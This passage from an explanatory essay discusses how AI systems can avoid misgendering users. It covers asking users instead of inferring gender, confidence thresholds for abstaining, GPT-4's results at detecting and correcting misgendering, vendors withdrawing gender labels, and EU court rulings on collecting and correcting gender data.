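If the text does depend on gender, the system can ask, usually best by asking about words rather than identity. For the Polish letter, it only needs to ask "Should I use feminine or masculine verb forms?", which the user can answer without stating their gender. The Arabic rewriting system described earlier uses the same kind of answer.

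A question about pronouns or titles can be open or multiple-choice. A list is quick to answer and easy for software to use, but people whose answer isn't on it have to choose a wrong one or give up. An open box accepts "xe" or the gender-neutral title "Mx", but the system then has to interpret whatever people type. A short list with a box for other answers and an option to decline is a reasonable compromise. The system also has to respect a refusal, for example by not guessing the answer from the user's name.

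Knowing someone's pronouns doesn't settle every choice of word, because someone who uses "she" may still dislike "lady". In *MISGENDERMENDER*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) used profiles of public figures that list pronouns and other gendered words separately, but they inferred the other words from the pronouns, giving feminine terms to people who use "she".

Answering can also be risky. The same researchers surveyed 33 adults in the United States who weren't cisgender or had changed the gendered words they use for themselves. Some wanted different words in different settings, such as neopronouns in LGBTQ+ spaces and "they" elsewhere. Others might want a system to correct mistakes in academic citations but not in job search materials. A site that asks once at sign-up and uses the answer everywhere could out these people to an employer.

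It is safer to ask for a user's gender only when a task requires it, explain where the answer will appear, and let the user change it later. Biometric Update's *Tech giants pressured to follow Google in removing gender labels* reports that Sasha Costanza-Chock of MIT similarly thinks any label a system puts on a person should be opt-in and revocable.

### Abstaining

A system that can't ask can still decline to guess when the evidence is weak. The number of people it mislabels is

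wrong labels = users × coverage × error rate among those labeled

Suppose a system has 1,000 users. If it labels only 10% of them and gets 10% of those labels wrong, it mislabels 10 people (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10). If it labels everyone with a 30% error rate, it mislabels 300.

The cautious system also gives far fewer correct labels, 90 instead of 700. Whether that matters depends on what a correct label is worth. Let b be the benefit of a correct gendered word compared with a neutral one, c the harm of a wrong one, and p the probability that the guess is right. Guessing is worthwhile only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

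p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong gendered word does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should guess only when it is more than 90% sure. If a correct gendered word is no better than a neutral one, the system should never guess. In English conversations the benefit of a correct guess is usually close to zero, since few users miss being called "sir". The benefit is larger in Hebrew, where neutral wording can be awkward, but asking a single question may still be better than guessing.

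Abstaining only helps if the system treats the other 900 people neutrally or asks them. A program that answers "unknown" and then uses masculine verbs for them treats them all as men. An instruction can be enough to make a chat model abstain. In the *DAIQ* experiment, a warning against stereotypes and an "Unknown" option nearly eliminated guesses about gender.

Confidence thresholds work less well for people who write in a way more typical of another gender. If 40 of the 1,000 users do so and all ten errors fall on them, the system misgenders a quarter of this group and nobody else. Its confidence scores can still be accurate on average. A score of 90% means that about nine in ten people with that score have the predicted gender, and a threshold cannot separate the tenth person from the other nine because they all have the same score.

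Raising the threshold may not help that person. A program that relies on hearts will score the 16-year-old boy from the Twitter game about as high as it scores teenage girls, so any threshold low enough to label the girls will also mislabel him.

### Correcting text automatically

A program could also find and fix misgendering in existing text. More than three-quarters of the people Hossain and colleagues surveyed wanted automatic detection. About two-thirds wanted automatic correction in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text, but only half wanted it on social media.

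Some respondents worried about free speech on social media. Another concern was that correcting a hostile person's post would make its author look like an ally and give transgender readers a false sense of safety. Correcting a chatbot's own text raises neither problem, since it doesn't hide any person's opinion.

Respondents had other fears that apply to chatbots too. Software that corrects pronouns needs a database of people's pronouns, which could out them or help someone target them. Poorly designed software might also censor legitimate text about transgender and non-binary people. Some respondents doubted that any database could capture preferences that change with time and setting. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited partly through Queer in AI and a society of non-binary scientists, so the respondents probably knew more about the technology than most people.

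To reduce the privacy risk, the researchers limited their dataset to 30 public figures who had openly stated their gender: ten non-binary people, ten trans men and ten trans women. It contains 3,790 social media posts, comments and model-written texts, which paid annotators marked for misgendering. The researchers then gave GPT-4 each person's profile and asked it to find the misgendering.

| Text | Share with misgendering | Share of misgendering GPT-4 found | Share of GPT-4's flags that were right | GPT-4's accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging anything |
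|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | 6.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| YouTube comments | 22.0% | 90.6% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 78.0% |
| Model-written text | 25.5% | 80.6% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 74.5% |

On the model-written text, GPT-4 was less accurate than a program that never flags anything. It found about 212 of the 263 cases of misgendering but also flagged about 284 harmless texts. The researchers designed some prompts to produce difficult sentences, so ordinary text should be easier. GPT-4 had trouble with quotations, questions and changes over time. For instance, it flagged a sentence whose writer used to think of the rapper Lil Uzi Vert as a "he-man" but no longer did.

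GPT-4 did much better at correction. According to human judges, it fixed the misgendering in 97% of cases and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A simple program that swapped gendered words fixed 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. In one model-written sentence, the writer used the former name of Andreja Pejić, who uses feminine terms, but disagreed with people who might think of her as a man. The word-swapping program corrected her name but also changed "man" to "woman", so the writer now disagreed with people who might think of her as a woman.

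These correction tests used only texts that annotators had already marked as misgendering. A real product would also change texts it had wrongly flagged, and the 4.6% doesn't measure the harm from those changes. Newer models handle stated pronouns better than 2023 models did, so they may raise fewer false alarms. Some respondents asked for a writing assistant that suggests changes for the writer to accept or reject, which would also make false alarms less harmful.

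### Correcting what a system remembers

When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, it let users view and delete individual saved memories. Users can use this control to remove a sentence such as "The user is a man", but it works less well if the model infers gender again from old conversations, which remain after the sentence is deleted.

A better design would store the gender a user states, mark it as user-stated, and let it override any later guess. It could also show where an inferred gender came from. If the system recorded a woman as a man because she mentioned her wife, she could then see the reason for the mistake and correct it. The dashboard described earlier goes further by letting users change the model's internal estimate.

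All of these controls put work on the person who was misgendered, who must first notice the error. People are less likely to notice it when the setting is hidden behind several menus, like Twitter's.

### Withdrawing the feature

Some companies have stopped offering gender labels. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* say that its image-labeling service would return "person" instead of "man" or "woman" from February 19, 2020, because appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. No later entry in the notes reverses the change. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes Scheuerman, who had led the Instagram study of face classifiers, as "very excited" that Google was taking the issue seriously.

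Microsoft followed in 2022, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its face service would stop offering gender classification to new customers that June and to existing ones a year later. It cited stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services as risks. In May 2026, *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, also from Microsoft, still listed gender as a retired feature.

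Both withdrawals cover less than they seem to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified people's gender from images when researchers asked it to in 2026. Microsoft's separate image-captioning service still uses "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default. Customers can choose neutral captions, though one user reported that the option changed the nouns but not the pronouns, producing "a person with her eyes closed".

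Microsoft's *Overview* of image descriptions acknowledges that captions occasionally call a man a woman, and separately advises customers to accept only captions above a confidence threshold. But a caption's confidence score covers more than the gendered word, so high confidence in "beach" and "dog" could lift a caption above the threshold even if the person's gender is wrong.

Removing gender classification can also deprive users of information. Microsoft kept it for accessibility apps such as Seeing AI, which describes people and surroundings to blind users. A blind user whose app says only "person" misses the apparent gender that a sighted person would notice.

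Amazon still offered male and female predictions from faces in March 2026, according to its AWS documentation. Amazon warns there that the predictions don't show gender identity, and recommends them for statistics about groups, such as the percentage of female users. That use is more defensible, but customers can still use the predicted label to greet someone.

### Two European rulings

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows organizations to collect only the personal data they need. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, required online customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The LGBTI rights association Mousse challenged this, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

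The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarizes the January ruling that addressing customers according to their presumed gender isn't essential to selling a train ticket, since the company could use generic, inclusive wording. A company may sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must tell customers what those interests are and use only the data it strictly needs. Customers' rights can still outweigh those interests, particularly if there is a risk of discrimination.

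The case then returned to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which ruled on July 31, 2025, according to ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets*. In *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, the court accepts that many customers expect to see their title, but points out that an optional field also allows this. Some services, such as sleeping compartments for women traveling alone, require gender data, but that doesn't justify asking every passenger. The company also couldn't defend the mandatory question by noting that customers may object afterwards.

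The ruling still allows some collection of gender data. ICS's *CJEU decides that a customer’s gender identity is not necessary data* (2025) lists optional titles, gender-parity rules and specialized healthcare as lawful reasons to collect it.

The other ruling, *Deldits*, concerns correction. An Iranian refugee in Hungary had received asylum in 2014 because of his transgender identity, but the asylum register listed him as female. In 2022 the authority refused to change the entry because he hadn't proved that he had had surgery. According to *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court ruled that authorities must correct inaccurate gender data. They may ask for reasonable evidence but can never require proof of surgery. Whether the data is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the purpose is to identify someone, the entry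 should apparently reflect the gender they live in.

Neither ruling decides what happens when a company infers gender. *Mousse* was about a title that customers had to state, and EUR-Lex's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) refers to national authorities that keep public registers. The reasoning in *Mousse* seems to extend to inferred gender, because a railway that doesn't need to know a customer's gender to address them has little reason to infer it from their emails. A court would still have to examine the particular system's purpose.

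The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, but this right is harder to apply to inferences. A stored label such as "female" looks like personal data if the company can link it to a user. However, the company might reply that the label means only "responds to ads aimed at women", which could be accurate for a man. A temporary estimate inside a language model is even harder to correct, because there may be no record to change.

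A similar argument about what a record means has succeeded in Hungary's supreme court. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a woman who asked the authorities to change "male" to "female" in the population register. The court refused because the register copies sex at birth from the birth records, so it considered the entry accurate. Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer, argues that the decision violates EU law because officials use the register to identify people today. The woman's side planned to take the case to Hungary's constitutional court.

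### When an audit needs gender data

If a company never records gender, it may be unable to tell whether it treats women and men equally. Stack Overflow doesn't collect its users' gender, and since 2023 it has left gender out of its developer survey because of privacy concerns. Amendola and colleagues wanted to know why men there have higher reputation scores. They started with about a million people who had answered questions and given a name and location, and inferred a gender for 622,995 of them. They labeled about 11% of this group as women.

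The study found no significant difference in quality between women's and men's answers, and no systematic bias in which answers people accepted. Men had higher scores mainly because they were more active. These findings, which required some kind of gender data, suggest that the site should reconsider how much its scores reward activity.

The result still depends on how accurate the labels are. Judged against human raters, the tool was right about roughly 90% of the people it labeled men and 80% of those it labeled women. If those rates held across the site and the errors were unrelated to whose answers people accepted, a measured gap would be 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 times the real one. The measured gaps in acceptance were under two percentage points, so the real ones could have been almost three.

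Self-report is the best source when an audit concerns gender identity, and it is the only reliable way to include non-binary people. A voluntary survey of a sample can be enough, and the company can keep the answers away from the systems that choose ads or write replies. The main weakness is that people who decline may differ from those who answer. If women who have had bad experiences on a site are less willing to state their gender, the survey will understate the problem.

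A group-level estimate is an alternative when the auditor needs totals and can't ask everyone. Suppose tests on people of known gender show that a classifier labels 80% of women and 10% of men "female". If it labels 38% of a site's users "female", the estimated share of women is

(0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%

The auditor can then discard the individual labels. But the calculation assumes that everyone is a woman or a man, and that the classifier's error rates are the same on this site as in the tests, which is often untrue of text classifiers.

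Perceived gender is the right measure for studying whether people discriminate based on what they see. A woman on Stack Overflow may choose a male-sounding username to avoid bias. If readers take her for a man, an audit of their behavior should count her as a man, but a study of how many women use the site should count her as a woman.

Chatbot auditors can often avoid labeling anyone's gender by inventing users and changing only the name or writing style in their requests. This tests whether the model responds to those cues, but it can't show whether real women get worse answers, which also depends on the topics they raise. For that, auditors need real conversations, preferably with people who have stated their own gender, as in the PRISM collection.
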